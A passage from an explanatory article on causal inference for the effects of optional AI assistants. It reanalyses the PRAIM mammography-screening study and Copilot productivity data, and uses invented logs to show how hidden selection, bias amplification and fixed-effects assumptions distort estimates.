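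Plain IPW adjusted for the same variables as overlap weighting but was prone to extreme weights because some groups of radiologists almost never used the AI viewer and others almost always did.

Choosing a method on simulated data keeps the real results from influencing the choice. But the simulation could test only the kind of selection the team had built into it, in which radiologists chose their viewer according to the tag, to varying degrees. If real radiologists also chose for a reason missing from the records, the simulation would not have revealed it.

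### Deciding what to adjust for

The team used a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, to choose which variables to adjust for. An analyst uses the graph to find variables that, when held fixed, leave the treatment's effect as the only link between treatment and outcome.

In PRAIM's graph, radiologists' attitudes affect whether they use AI, and their skill affects how many cancers they find. The team therefore adjusted for the 547 "reader sets", the exact groups of two or three radiologists who read each examination. With this adjustment, the study largely compares examinations read with AI to examinations the same radiologists read without it.

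The other confounder is whether the woman has cancer, which affects the tag and, through it, the choice of viewer. The records show only the cancers that someone found, so the team could not adjust for cancer directly and adjusted for the tag instead. This is enough if cancer affects the choice of viewer only through the tag, because the choice then does not depend on cancer among examinations with the same tag.

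That condition may not hold. Suppose a radiologist opens an untagged examination in Vara's viewer, sees a suspicious shadow, and moves to her usual software because she wants synchronized zoom or expects a consensus conference. Her choice then depends on what she saw in the image, and adjusting for the tag does not remove that dependence. The reasons radiologists gave for switching would apply more strongly to a suspicious untagged examination than to an unremarkable one.

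Eisemann and colleagues tested 12 statements that the graph implies about which variables should be unrelated once others are held fixed, and all 12 passed. Such tests can reveal errors in a graph but can't prove it complete, because a graph with an additional hidden cause may imply the same statements.

### What the adjustment changed

The published counts allow a simple comparison within each level of the tag.

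| Examinations | With AI | Without AI | Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | Recalls per 1,000, with and without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 | 0.13 and 0.23 | 12.3 and 10.8 |
| Not tagged normal | 105,848 | 93,915 | 15.7 and 12.5 | 91.6 and 69.9 |
| All | 260,739 | 201,079 | 6.4 and 6.0 | 44.5 and 38.4 |

Recalls were more common with AI at both levels of the tag, so they must still be more common with AI after adjusting for the tag alone by averaging the two levels, as in the invented log. This adjustment makes the rise in recalls larger, as the middle column of the next table shows. The last column gives Eisemann and colleagues' main results, which use overlap weights to adjust for both the tag and the reader set.

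| Per 1,000 women, with and without AI | Raw | Adjusted for the tag alone | Adjusted for tag and reader set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 and 6.0 (+8%) | 6.9 and 5.6 (+23%) | 6.7 and 5.7 (+17.6%) |
| Recalls | 44.5 and 38.4 (+16%) | 46.6 and 36.4 (+28%) | 37.4 and 38.3 (−2.5%) |

The 95% confidence interval is +5.7% to +30.8% for detection and −6.5% to +1.7% for recalls. Weighting also reversed the difference in the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer. This share was lower with AI in the raw data (14.5% against 15.6%) and higher with AI after weighting (17.9% against 14.9%).

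The software-switching explanation accounts for why the raw gain in detection was too small, but not for the recall result. That reversal must come from adjusting for the reader set, or from the different population that overlap weights describe. After weighting, the recall rate without AI hardly moved, from 38.4 to 38.3, while the rate with AI fell from 44.5 to 37.4. A likely explanation is that some reader sets with high recall rates used the AI viewer for almost everything. They would raise the raw rate in the AI group but have little weight in the adjusted one.

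If so, the adjustment correctly stopped those radiologists' habits from being counted as an effect of AI, but the study also provides little evidence about how AI affected their recall rates. Similarly, of the 547 reader sets, 387 had examinations in the AI group and 485 in the control group, but only 325 had both. The other 222 provide no comparison between the same radiologists working with and without AI.

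### How sturdy the estimate is

When Eisemann and colleagues also adjusted for the woman's age, her breast density, whether it was her first screening and whether a third radiologist supervised, the gain stayed at 17.6%. This is reassuring about density, since dense breasts make cancers harder to see and were more common in the AI group (36.4% against 31.4%). Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of reader sets gave a gain of 19.0%, with an interval of 7.4% to 31.8%, and trimmed IPW gave similar results.

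They also compared examinations directly within each combination of reader set and tag, and the results agreed with the main ones. This check is useful because only some radiologists chose their viewer according to the tag, and a propensity model with separate effects for tag and reader set would not account for this.

To check whether chance could explain the gain, the team also drew 1,000 random subsets, each containing 80% of the data, and found an average gain of 17.4%. Hidden selection would be present in every subset, so this check can't detect it. The paper doesn't mention clustering its standard errors by radiologist, so the reported interval may be too narrow.

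The paper never adjusts for the date of screening, although the public data give it to the nearest half-year. Radiologists had less reason to leave Vara's viewer once it offered synchronized zoom, and the AI models changed too. If detection rates also changed over those 20 months, for example because radiologists gained experience, some of that change could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

### What the placebo analysis can show

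The team's last check was a placebo analysis, which estimated an effect of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. Eisemann and colleagues interpret this as "indicating no residual confounding". *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* explains that a placebo test looks for an association that should be absent if the analysis is sound. How much a result near zero proves depends on what the analyst tested in place of the real treatment, which the PRAIM paper does not specify.

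One clue is that the team used DoWhy, a Python package for causal analysis. In the placebo test described in DoWhy's *Refute the obtained estimate*, the analyst replaces the treatment with an independent random variable. This is like tossing a coin for each examination and labeling heads "AI". The two groups would differ only by chance, even in what radiologists had noticed in the images, so the estimated effect would be close to zero even if hidden selection had badly distorted the real comparison. This test can catch programming errors, but not hidden selection.

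The paper also says that the placebo analysis kept the model's assumptions and the confounding from reading behaviour, so the team may have assigned the placebo more often to tagged examinations and to some reader sets. That would be a better test because it would show whether the weights remove selection based on those two variables, but it would still contain no selection based on anything else.

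A placebo can reveal hidden selection only if it shares the unrecorded causes of the real choice. Rohde and Hazlett (2023) discuss placebo treatments that may have similar causes to the real treatment but can't affect the outcome. If Vara's viewer had been available for a few months with its AI features switched off, radiologists' decisions to use it in those months would be close to such a placebo. A difference in detection between the viewers would then suggest that radiologists sent different cases to each, or that the viewer itself affected detection.

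The interval is also too wide to support a claim of no residual confounding. It includes a false gain of 11.6%, and correcting for a bias of that size would reduce the estimated benefit from 17.6% to about 5%. *DoWhy* warns that no general method can validate a causal estimate, and that its own tests check only some of the assumptions.

### What a two-level tag leaves out

Untagged examinations made up 43% of the total and contained 2,836 of the 2,881 cancers found. They range from images that narrowly missed the "normal" tag to images with an obvious tumour, and the main analysis treats them all alike. The AI gave each examination a score between 0 and 1 that could distinguish them, but the public data set contains only the resulting categories.

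One of those categories, the safety net, allows a partial check, because the software recorded whether each examination met its threshold even in the control group, where nobody saw the alert. Among untagged examinations, the share that met it was slightly higher in the AI group (3.7%, or 3,959 of 105,848) than in the control group (3.3%, or 3,140 of 93,915). If radiologists had moved suspicious untagged cases to their usual software, we would expect the AI group to have a smaller share of these most suspicious examinations.

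This small gap could matter a great deal. If radiologists find a cancer in 30% of such examinations, a difference of 0.4 points produces about 1.2 additional cancers per 1,000 untagged examinations, or 0.5 per 1,000 women. That is half the size of the estimated effect of AI, which is 1.0 per 1,000. Some or all of the gap may lie between reader sets, in which case the study has already adjusted for it. Since the data and analysis code are public, another team could add the safety-net category to the propensity model and see whether the estimate changes. Finding out how strong hidden selection would have to be to explain the whole result requires a separate calculation.

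The safety net also provides evidence of how AI might have raised detection. In the AI group, radiologists saw its alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women. Some of these cancers would probably have been found without the alert, although Eisemann and colleagues say they would have been missed. The alert depends on one radiologist's reading, and the second radiologist may already have called the examination suspicious, which would have led to a consensus conference anyway.

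So the alerts probably added fewer than 0.8 detected cancers per 1,000 women, while the estimated total gain was 1.0. AI may have helped in other ways, such as by leaving radiologists more time for untagged examinations. But the confidence interval for the total gain is 0.3 to 1.7, so the alerts could also account for all of it. Even if hidden selection biased the overall estimate, the alerts make it plausible that AI found some additional cancers.

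Vara paid for the study, and the data came from the database it uses to monitor its product. According to the simulation report, three authors were Vara employees with stock options and a fourth had received consulting and speaking fees from the company. These ties are a reason for an independent reanalysis, though releasing the data and code makes one much easier.

### Reading time and automation

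PRAIM offers weaker evidence on whether the AI saved time. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others. But tagged examinations are easier, so radiologists would probably read them faster even without the tag. The team also had no reading times from the control group for comparison, so the difference doesn't show that the tag saved time.

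Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the tagged examinations. Reading work would fall by 56.7%. The AI group would lose only the 20 cancers that radiologists found among its tagged examinations, so detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group. Recalls would be 15.0% lower. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the other examinations as they did in the study. They might become more suspicious if they saw only examinations that the AI had not cleared, or more tired without easy ones in between.

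### Comparison with a randomised trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial run by Kristina Lång and colleagues, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning women to AI-supported or standard reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial, which included 105,915 women, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. The ratio is 1.29 (interval 1.09 to 1.51), compared with 1.18 (interval 1.06 to 1.31) in PRAIM.

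Both studies found a benefit, but they tested different ways of using AI. The trial's registration, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, describes a different product, Transpara, which scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas. In PRAIM, two radiologists read every examination, and the alert appeared only after a radiologist had found nothing suspicious.

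MASAI therefore measured the effect of a whole system, which removed the second reader from most examinations and cut reading work by 44%. PRAIM measured the effect of adding AI to at least one of two readings, mainly for radiologists who used it only some of the time. Doctors also recalled fewer women in MASAI, about 2% in an early analysis, which was roughly half the rate in PRAIM.

Even if the two effects should be the same, comparing them could easily miss hidden selection. If selection had inflated PRAIM's detection rate with AI by 10%, the corrected ratio would be 1.07, with an interval of about 0.96 to 1.19, which still overlaps with MASAI's.

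Ciurescu and colleagues group PRAIM with four other nonrandomised studies and rate the certainty of that group's evidence as very low, because "a tight interval around a confounded estimate is still a confounded estimate". They object to PRAIM specifically because radiologists who opted for AI may differ from those who didn't. This is less serious than it sounds, because adjusting for the reader set compares radiologists largely with themselves. Their objection doesn't cover a bigger concern, which is that the same radiologists chose which cases to read with AI.

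They also argue that the nonrandomised studies show larger gains than the trials, as we would expect from confounding. But their combined ratio for the trials, 1.13, mixes three different uses of AI, and they advise against relying on it. The gain in MASAI, the trial they trust most, was larger than the gain in PRAIM.

### Whether the additional cancers matter

Finding more cancers helps women only if earlier treatment improves their outcomes. In PRAIM, 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some cases would never cause harm. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, with an interval from −4.3% to 21.3%, so the study does not clearly show that AI found more invasive cancers.

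Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next one, give a better idea of the benefit. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that MASAI found 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, which met the trial's standard for noninferiority. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine interval cancers in PRAIM after two to three years of follow-up, but no results appear to have been published by December 2026.

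Those results could also help detect hidden selection. If AI made no difference and the AI group already had 17.6% more cancers, radiologists would have missed proportionally more of them too, so interval cancers should be about 17.6% more common in that group. If AI helped radiologists find cancers, interval cancers should be equally common or rarer. A clear excess of interval cancers in the AI group, after weighting the groups as in the main analysis, would be strong evidence that the groups were not alike, though a small difference could be due to chance.

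## How unrecorded reasons for using the assistant break the estimate

The invented log gives an average effect of +5.2 points whichever way an analyst adjusts for difficulty. That figure assumes that, among hard cases, operators' decisions to use the assistant were unrelated to how the cases would turn out. Without that assumption, the same counts are compatible with a true effect of +10.0 points or −0.4 points.

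### Two worlds behind one log

Suppose the routine cases stay as they were, with a real gain of 2 points, but the 4,000 hard cases fall into two halves that the log doesn't distinguish. Operators used the assistant on 90% of one half and 50% of the other. In world one, the heavy-use half consists of cases the operator found unclear. In world two, it consists of cases that went to stronger operators, who like the assistant but do slightly worse with it, perhaps because they sometimes drop a right answer for a wrong suggestion.

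| Hard cases | Right without the assistant | Right with it | Assisted cases in the log | Unassisted cases in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World one: unclear | 35% | 65% | 1,170 right of 1,800 | 70 right of 200 |
| World one: clear | 65% | 79% | 790 right of 1,000 | 650 right of 1,000 |
| World one: total | 50% | 72% | 1,960 right of 2,800 | 720 right of 1,200 |
| World two: stronger operators | 85% | 80% | 1,440 right of 1,800 | 170 right of 200 |
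| World two: other operators | 55% | 52% | 520 right of 1,000 | 550 right of 1,000 |
| World two: total | 70% | 66% | 1,960 right of 2,800 | 720 right of 1,200 |

In both worlds, the totals in the last two columns match the counts in the invented log. But in world one the assistant adds 22 points on hard cases, so its average effect is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 22 = +10.0. In world two it subtracts 4 points on hard cases, so its average effect is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

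Every method of adjustment returns +5.2 in both worlds, because the log's rows are identical in both. An organisation that relied on the log would expect to lose 304 right decisions by withdrawing the assistant. It would actually lose 704 in world one and gain 96 in world two.

### The size of the error

The error is easiest to derive for the effect on assisted cases (ATT). It comes from applying the 60% success rate of unassisted hard cases to the assisted ones. Let U be 1 for the half with heavy use and 0 for the other half. Then

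error in the ATT = γ₀ × λ

where γ₀ is the difference U makes to the success rate without the assistant, and λ is the share of assisted cases with U = 1 minus the share of unassisted cases with U = 1. Those shares are 1,800 of 2,800 and 200 of 1,200, so λ is 64.3% − 16.7%, or 47.6 points, in both worlds. In world one, γ₀ is 35 − 65 = −30 points and the error is −14.3. The true ATT on hard cases is 24.3 points and the log shows 10. In world two, γ₀ is 85 − 55 = +30, the error is +14.3, and the log shows the same 10 points when the truth is −4.3.

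The average effect (ATE) also needs the success rate with the assistant over all hard cases, which the log can get wrong too. Write π for the share of all hard cases with U = 1, π₁ and π₀ for the shares among assisted and unassisted cases, and γ₁ for the difference U makes when operators do use the assistant:

error in the ATE = γ₁(π₁ − π) − γ₀(π₀ − π)

In world one this is −14 × 0.143 − (−30) × (−0.333) = −12 points on hard cases, or −4.8 points over the whole log. In world two it is +14 points on hard cases, or +5.6 over the whole log. If the hidden factor has the same effect with and without the assistant, the formula simplifies to γ × λ, the version that *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children's Educational Attainment?* uses to test its estimates.

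Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, prove a general form that covers machine-learned estimates and hidden factors of any kind:

true effect − estimate = mean of [ (g − g_s) × (α − α_s) ]

Here g is the success rate given the logged features, the hidden factor and whether the operator used the assistant, and g_s is the same rate when the hidden factor is unknown. The inverse propensity weights are α when the hidden factor is known and α_s when it is not, and both are negative for unassisted cases. In world one, the 200 unclear cases that operators handled alone contribute 8.3 of the 12 points of error, though they are only 5% of the hard cases. Each should have a weight of 10 but gets 3.3, and the success rate estimated for them from the log is 60% when the true rate is 35%.

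Because the formula averages a product, a factor that strongly affects both use and results can still add no bias. Suppose operators open the assistant for the clearest cases, to save typing, and for the most obscure ones, to get advice. If operators working alone would do equally well, on average, on the cases they take to the assistant and the ones they don't, this pattern of use doesn't bias the ATT estimate.

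### Doubt and skill

Operators who take doubtful cases to the assistant make it look worse than it is, as in world one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, such as forecasting a share price or dividing money, and asked before each decision whether they would like to discuss it with a chatbot. People wanted the chatbot more often for complex tasks and for tasks with a correct answer. A difficulty label can capture that kind of complexity, but not an operator's doubt about a particular case.

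The same pattern appears in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three with optional AI help. Players who wanted some form of AI help in future games reported 25% more mental effort than players who wanted none, and those who reported more effort earned less. But the players who wanted no AI had been the least confident beforehand, so finding the game hard was not the same as lacking confidence.

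Skill can bias the estimate in either direction. If strong or careful operators use the assistant most, as in world two, the estimate is too high because it includes the effect of their own skill or care. For example, an operator who rereads the file before deciding may also be more likely to run a last check with the assistant. If weak operators use it most, the estimate is too low. In bargaining games where the AI could make offers on a player's behalf, players who never used it for an offer earned more than those who did (0.218 against 0.201 on a scale based on the largest possible gain). Zhu and colleagues suspect that able bargainers preferred to make their own offers. But the AI's offers may also have raised earnings for everyone, since both groups earned more than players in an earlier study without AI (0.179).

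Users of an optional tool often differ from non-users in recorded ways too. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a hospital experiment, patients with free access to a chatbot used it before 998 of 5,828 visits. Younger, male, employed and first-time patients were more likely to use it. An analyst whose records lacked employment status couldn't adjust for it, and the same problem arises when the users are operators instead of patients.

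Stable differences in skill are easier to handle than differences in doubt. An operator identifier lets an analyst compare each person with themselves, but this doesn't correct for doubt, which varies from case to case for the same person.

### Expected gain

An operator may also open the assistant because she expects it to help with this particular case. Economists call this the Roy model, after Andrew Roy, who in 1951 analysed how people sort themselves into the occupations that pay them best. In its simplest form, the operator uses the assistant when

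Y(1) − Y(0) > c

where c is the cost of using it, such as the time it takes. Some developers in a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, behaved this way when they withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

Selection on gain always risks biasing the estimate of the ATE, but the estimate of the ATT can remain unbiased. Estimating the ATT requires unassisted cases only to estimate Y(0), so the choice to use the assistant must be unrelated to Y(0) among cases that look the same in the log, but it may depend on Y(1) in any way. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (Ding, VanderWeele and Robins, 2017) traces this point to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins.

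Suppose that in a third world, half the hard cases concern topics the assistant covers well. Operators alone get 60% right on either kind of topic. With the assistant, they get 75% right on well-covered topics and 61% on the others, and they use it on 90% and 50% of the cases, as before. The log again shows 1,960 right decisions in 2,800 hard cases with the assistant and 720 in 1,200 without it. The estimated ATT of 7.6 points is now correct, because operators' unaided success is the same on both kinds of topic. However, the true ATE is 4.4 points, not the estimated 5.2. Extending the assistant to every case would gain 136 right decisions, not the 216 estimated from the log, because operators have already used it on most of the cases where it helps.

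This exception rarely applies when the result is simply right or wrong. The assistant can only correct a case the operator would otherwise have got wrong, so cases with a large expected gain tend to be cases with low unaided success. World one follows this pattern, with a gain of 30 points on unclear cases and 14 on clear ones. Its true ATT over the whole log is 17.6 points, not 7.6.

When experts choose well using information the records omit, the records can also make a compulsory rule look better than it is. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, give a toy example with two treatments and a factor that experts can see but the records omit. With outcomes expressed as benefits, experts who usually pick the better treatment achieve 1.2 per case. Patients who got the first treatment averaged 1.6, so an algorithm that doesn't account for the unrecorded factor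 would recommend that treatment for everyone. Giving it to everyone would achieve only 1.0 per case, because the 1.6 came mostly from patients whom the experts had rightly chosen for it.

### Busy and productive periods

The fourth reason is the operator's schedule that week, rather than anything about the case. An engineer might finish 10 tasks in a week without meetings and 6 in a week full of them, whether or not she uses an assistant. She uses it in 80% of the weeks without meetings, because she is at her desk, and in 40% of the others. If the two kinds of week are equally common, she averages 8.7 tasks in weeks when she uses the assistant and 7.0 in weeks when she doesn't. The assistant therefore appears to raise her output by 24% when it has no effect. Comparing her only with herself doesn't remove this error.

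Pressure can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If operators open the assistant when the queue is long and also make more mistakes then, the assistant will look worse than it is. The log may record queue length, but it is less likely to record a deadline, a bad night's sleep or a colleague's absence.

### Do operators know when the assistant helps them?

The Roy model assumes that people can predict their own gain. Recent experiments suggest that they are poor at this, at least on short tasks. Yu and colleagues asked 600 people to predict how long simple tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and randomly assigned 1,001 people to do the tasks one way or the other.

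| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People were good at estimating how long they would take on their own, but they badly underestimated how long they would take with AI. On the easy versions of the tasks, AI made them 10 seconds slower. They also expected AI to reduce mental effort by 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, but the actual reduction was 0.62.

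The predictions and the timings came from separate samples, so comparing them gives the average error but not how well any individual predicts. The analysis also left out wrong and careless answers, so it covers speed and effort but not accuracy. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which is old by late 2026 standards.

For selection on gain, the average error matters less than whether people can tell which tasks the AI will help with. Someone who overestimates the time saved by a minute on every task will use the AI too often, but still mostly where it helps. The evidence on whether people can tell is mixed. A companion experiment with 1,237 people, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), found that AI saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and nothing on easy ones. People do choose AI more often for difficult tasks. But participants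 expected it to speed up 18 of the 24 tasks, and it clearly sped up only three. On a logic problem, they expected to save more than two minutes but took almost two minutes longer, apparently because the chatbot's answers were long and hard to follow.

Conlon and Schwardmann offer some evidence that people can tell when a chatbot will help them. They recorded whether participants wanted the chatbot before randomly deciding who got it, and those who had wanted it rated the conversation as more useful afterwards. But these ratings don't measure actual gains, and people may rate a conversation more generously if they asked for it. In the bargaining games, 44% of players preferred an AI that suggested moves and 19% preferred one that acted for them, yet only the second showed any sign of raising earnings. Zhu and colleagues found that this gain was not statistically significant after correcting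 for multiple comparisons.

Habit also affects whether people use AI. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned some people to use AI on two tasks. Those people then chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% among people who had done the first two alone.

Operators who judge the gain poorly can still make choices that bias the ATT estimate. An operator who wrongly expects help with a case usually has a reason, such as how difficult the case looks, and that reason may well predict how she would have done alone, Y(0). Her choice then depends on Y(0), though hardly at all on the true gain.

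An analyst also can't rely on operators to explain afterwards why they used the assistant. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people often mentioned quality and personalisation when reflecting on their preferences, but neither predicted which emails they wanted AI help with. The paper suggests that people give reasons that sound professional. A "reason for use" field in the log may therefore not record the operator's actual reason.

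### Why more rows and better models do not help

With a million independent cases in the same proportions, the 95% interval, which already excluded the true value in both worlds, would narrow to 5.0–5.4. Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, calls this a bias of identification rather than estimation. More data would not distinguish the two worlds, because both would still produce the same log.

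A better model helps only when the log contains some trace of the hidden factor. If unclear cases tend to have longer or vaguer notes, a model that uses the notes can recover part of what the operator saw. Without such a trace, the analyst can only bound the effect by considering how strong the hidden factor could plausibly be.

### When adjusting for another column makes the error larger

Adjusting for a logged column that predicts use well can increase the bias from unrecorded reasons for use. Suppose an organisation gives licences to a random half of its operators, and the others can use the assistant only through a shared account. The assistant has no effect. Operators get 40% of unclear cases and 80% of clear ones right, the two kinds are equally common, and the log doesn't distinguish them. Licence holders use the assistant on 90% of unclear and 70% of clear cases, and the others on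 30% and 10%. If both groups handle the same number of cases, accuracy is 56% with the assistant and 64% without it, a gap of 8 percentage points. Adjusting for licences, by comparing cases within each group, widens the gap to 12.5 points.

| Comparison | Right when assisted | Right when unassisted | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 56.0% | 64.0% | −8.0 points |
| Licence holders only | 57.5% | 70.0% | −12.5 points |
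| Operators without a licence | 50.0% | 62.5% | −12.5 points |

Adjusting for licences increases the error by more than half. Across all cases, much of the difference in use comes from who has a licence, which is effectively random. Among licence holders, that random variation is gone, so doubt explains a larger share of the difference in use.

Pearl derives the size of the increase for a linear model. Give every variable a mean of zero and a variance of one, and let Z be the licence:

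use = c₃Z + c₁U + noise

result = c₀ × use + c₂U + noise

Without adjustment, a one-unit difference in use goes with a difference of c₁ in U, so the bias is c₁c₂. Holding Z fixed leaves use with a variance of only 1 − c₃², while its covariance with U is still c₁, because Z and U are unrelated. A one-unit difference in use now goes with a difference of c₁/(1 − c₃²) in U, and the bias becomes

c₁c₂ / (1 − c₃²)

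In the licence example, the correlation between licence and use is 0.6, so the factor is 1/(1 − 0.36), or 1.56, which turns 8 points into 12.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor would be more than 5.

Real logs aren't linear, and adjusting for licence doesn't always increase the bias. Ding and colleagues prove that such adjustment can't reduce the bias in a wide class of models. These include models where licence and doubt both raise use and their effects add up, provided that doubt also pushes results in a consistent direction. They also drew a million random sets of probabilities for a yes/no version of the problem, and adjustment increased the error in 68% of them. That figure is a share of possible models and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. In a real data set on schooling and family size, adjusting for a variable like licence changed the estimate only from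 1.77 to 1.76.

It is harder to decide whether to adjust for a column that also affects results. If licences in the example had gone to weaker operators, whose success rate was 10 points lower on every kind of case, adjusting for licences would reduce the error only slightly, from −14 points to −12.5. But if the column affects results only weakly, leaving it out can give a smaller error. In a simulation in *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), adjusting for a variable of this kind increased the bias by about 65%, even though the variable was a confounder.

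Pearl therefore recommends ranking columns by how much they matter for results rather than by how well they predict use. For doubtful columns, Ding and colleagues suggest running the analysis with and without them and investigating further if the answers differ. The analyst may not be able to tell from the log alone which answer to trust, and so has to find out how the organisation allocated its licences.

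If licences were allocated at random, and a licence affects results only through use of the assistant, the change from −8 to −12.5 is evidence of hidden selection, because without hidden selection both figures would be zero apart from chance. Comparing licence holders with other operators is then more useful than adjusting for licences. Both groups get 60% of their cases right, which correctly suggests that the assistant has no effect.

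## Comparing operators with their own earlier work

If the log identifies the operator on each case, an analyst can compare each operator's cases with the assistant only to that same operator's cases without it. Two worlds fit the invented log. This comparison corrects the estimate in world two, where the stronger operators use the assistant most, but not in world one, where operators use it for cases they find unclear.

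In world two, comparing each operator's assisted hard cases with their own unassisted ones shows losses of 5 points for the stronger operators and 3 for the others, which average to the true effect of −4. In world one, each operator's doubt varies from case to case, so the comparison still understates the gain on hard cases, showing 10 points instead of the true 22.

### Fixed effects

Analysts usually make this comparison with a regression that gives every operator a separate intercept, or fixed effect:

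Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βAᵢₜ + error

Yᵢₜ is operator i's result in week t, and Aᵢₜ is 1 if the operator uses the assistant that week and 0 otherwise. The operator's fixed effect, αᵢ, accounts for skill, role and anything else that stays the same throughout the log. The week's fixed effect, δₜ, accounts for holidays, company-wide deadlines and anything else that changes everyone's results by the same amount. The coefficient β measures how much better an operator does in weeks when she uses the assistant than in her other weeks.

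Operators who always or never use the assistant help estimate only the week effects. Among the rest, those whose use varies more get more weight. On world two's hard cases, the regression would return −3.5 points instead of −4, because operators who used the assistant half the time would count nearly three times as much as those who used it 90% of the time.

The regression assumes strict exogeneity, meaning that use is unrelated to the potential outcomes in any period, given the recorded features and the fixed effects (*Causal Inference in Longitudinal Data under Unknown Interference*, 2021). Past use therefore must not affect current results, and past results must not affect current use (Imai and Kim, *When Should We Use Unit Fixed Effects Regression Models for Causal Inference*, 2019). Operators can easily violate the first condition by learning from the assistant, and the second by turning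 to it after a bad week.

An operator who learns from the assistant also makes better decisions in later weeks when she doesn't use it, so comparing those weeks with her assisted weeks underestimates the gain. *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects* (2020) proves that fixed-effects estimates are biased, even in large samples, when effects carry over and use in one period is correlated with use in the next.

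Fixed effects also leave in place any reason for use that changes from week to week, such as a week without meetings.

### Copilot and pull requests at Microsoft

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, used this design on 16,223 engineers in Microsoft's Cloud+AI organisation over 43 weeks of 2025. They considered a randomised trial infeasible because engineers already relied on Copilot, although researchers have run such trials elsewhere. They counted each engineer's weekly suggestions, prompts and acceptances in the code editor, and compared the pull requests the same engineer completed at four levels of use.

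| Interactions in the week | Share of engineer-weeks | Pull requests, compared with the same engineer's zero-use weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% | |
| 1–41 | 22.6% | +21.0% |
| 42–164 | 22.5% | +39.4% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% |

The regression also controls for the hours the engineer spent in code editors and web browsers that week. The data cover 413,732 engineer-weeks, so the standard error of the last figure is only 1.6 points, even after allowing for similarities among engineers with the same manager. Chance is therefore a minor concern compared with hidden selection.

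Heilman and colleagues assume that an engineer's use of Copilot in a given week doesn't depend on unrecorded factors that also affect how many pull requests she completes, once they control for coding time, browser time and fixed effects. This is the condition of no hidden selection, applied to weeks instead of cases. They say they can't test it directly, and that easier tasks or bursts of motivation could still violate it.

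The lowest level of use gives a reason to take those threats seriously. Forty-one interactions a week is about eight per working day, and some are only suggestions the engineer may have ignored. So little help seems unlikely to produce a fifth more pull requests. Copilot also makes suggestions as engineers type code, so an engineer with no interactions in a week probably wrote little code in the editor that week, however long it was open.

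### Holding coding time constant

Without the control for coding time, the analysis would largely compare weeks full of coding with weeks full of meetings. But using AI may itself change how much time engineers spend coding. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge this and call their estimate an efficiency effect, meaning more pull requests for the same measured effort. They argue that it probably understates the total effect on output, since it leaves out whatever engineers produce in the hours they save.

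That argument holds only if engineers spend the saved hours on more pull requests. Suppose a manager assigns an engineer four pull requests in light weeks and eight in heavy ones. Without the assistant, she needs 10 hours of coding for the four and 20 for the eight. The assistant halves her coding time, and she spends the saved hours on design documents.

| Week | Pull requests | Coding hours alone | Coding hours with the assistant |
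|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Heavy | 8 | 20 | 10 |

Among an engineer's weeks with 10 hours of coding, the assisted ones have eight pull requests and the unassisted ones have four. The assistant appears to double her output, but it has only doubled her output per coding hour. That is valuable, but she completes as many pull requests as before, so an organisation that expected twice as many would be disappointed. Heilman and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that engineers don't systematically move the saved time to other work.

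Controlling for hours in the editor can also bias the estimate downwards. If the assistant kept engineers in the editor longer without changing their output, assisted weeks would look less productive than unassisted weeks with the same hours.

### Subtracting the change among colleagues

When operators take up an assistant at a known date, an analyst can compare their work before and after it. Other things change over the same period, so the analyst subtracts the change among colleagues who didn't take it up. This is difference-in-differences:

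effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose adopters go from 20 pull requests a month to 26, and other engineers go from 12 to 14. The estimated effect on adopters is 6 − 2 = 4 pull requests. The adopters' head start of eight drops out. In its place, the method needs parallel trends, meaning that without the assistant the adopters' average would have changed as much as the others' did:

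E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | adopted] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | did not adopt]

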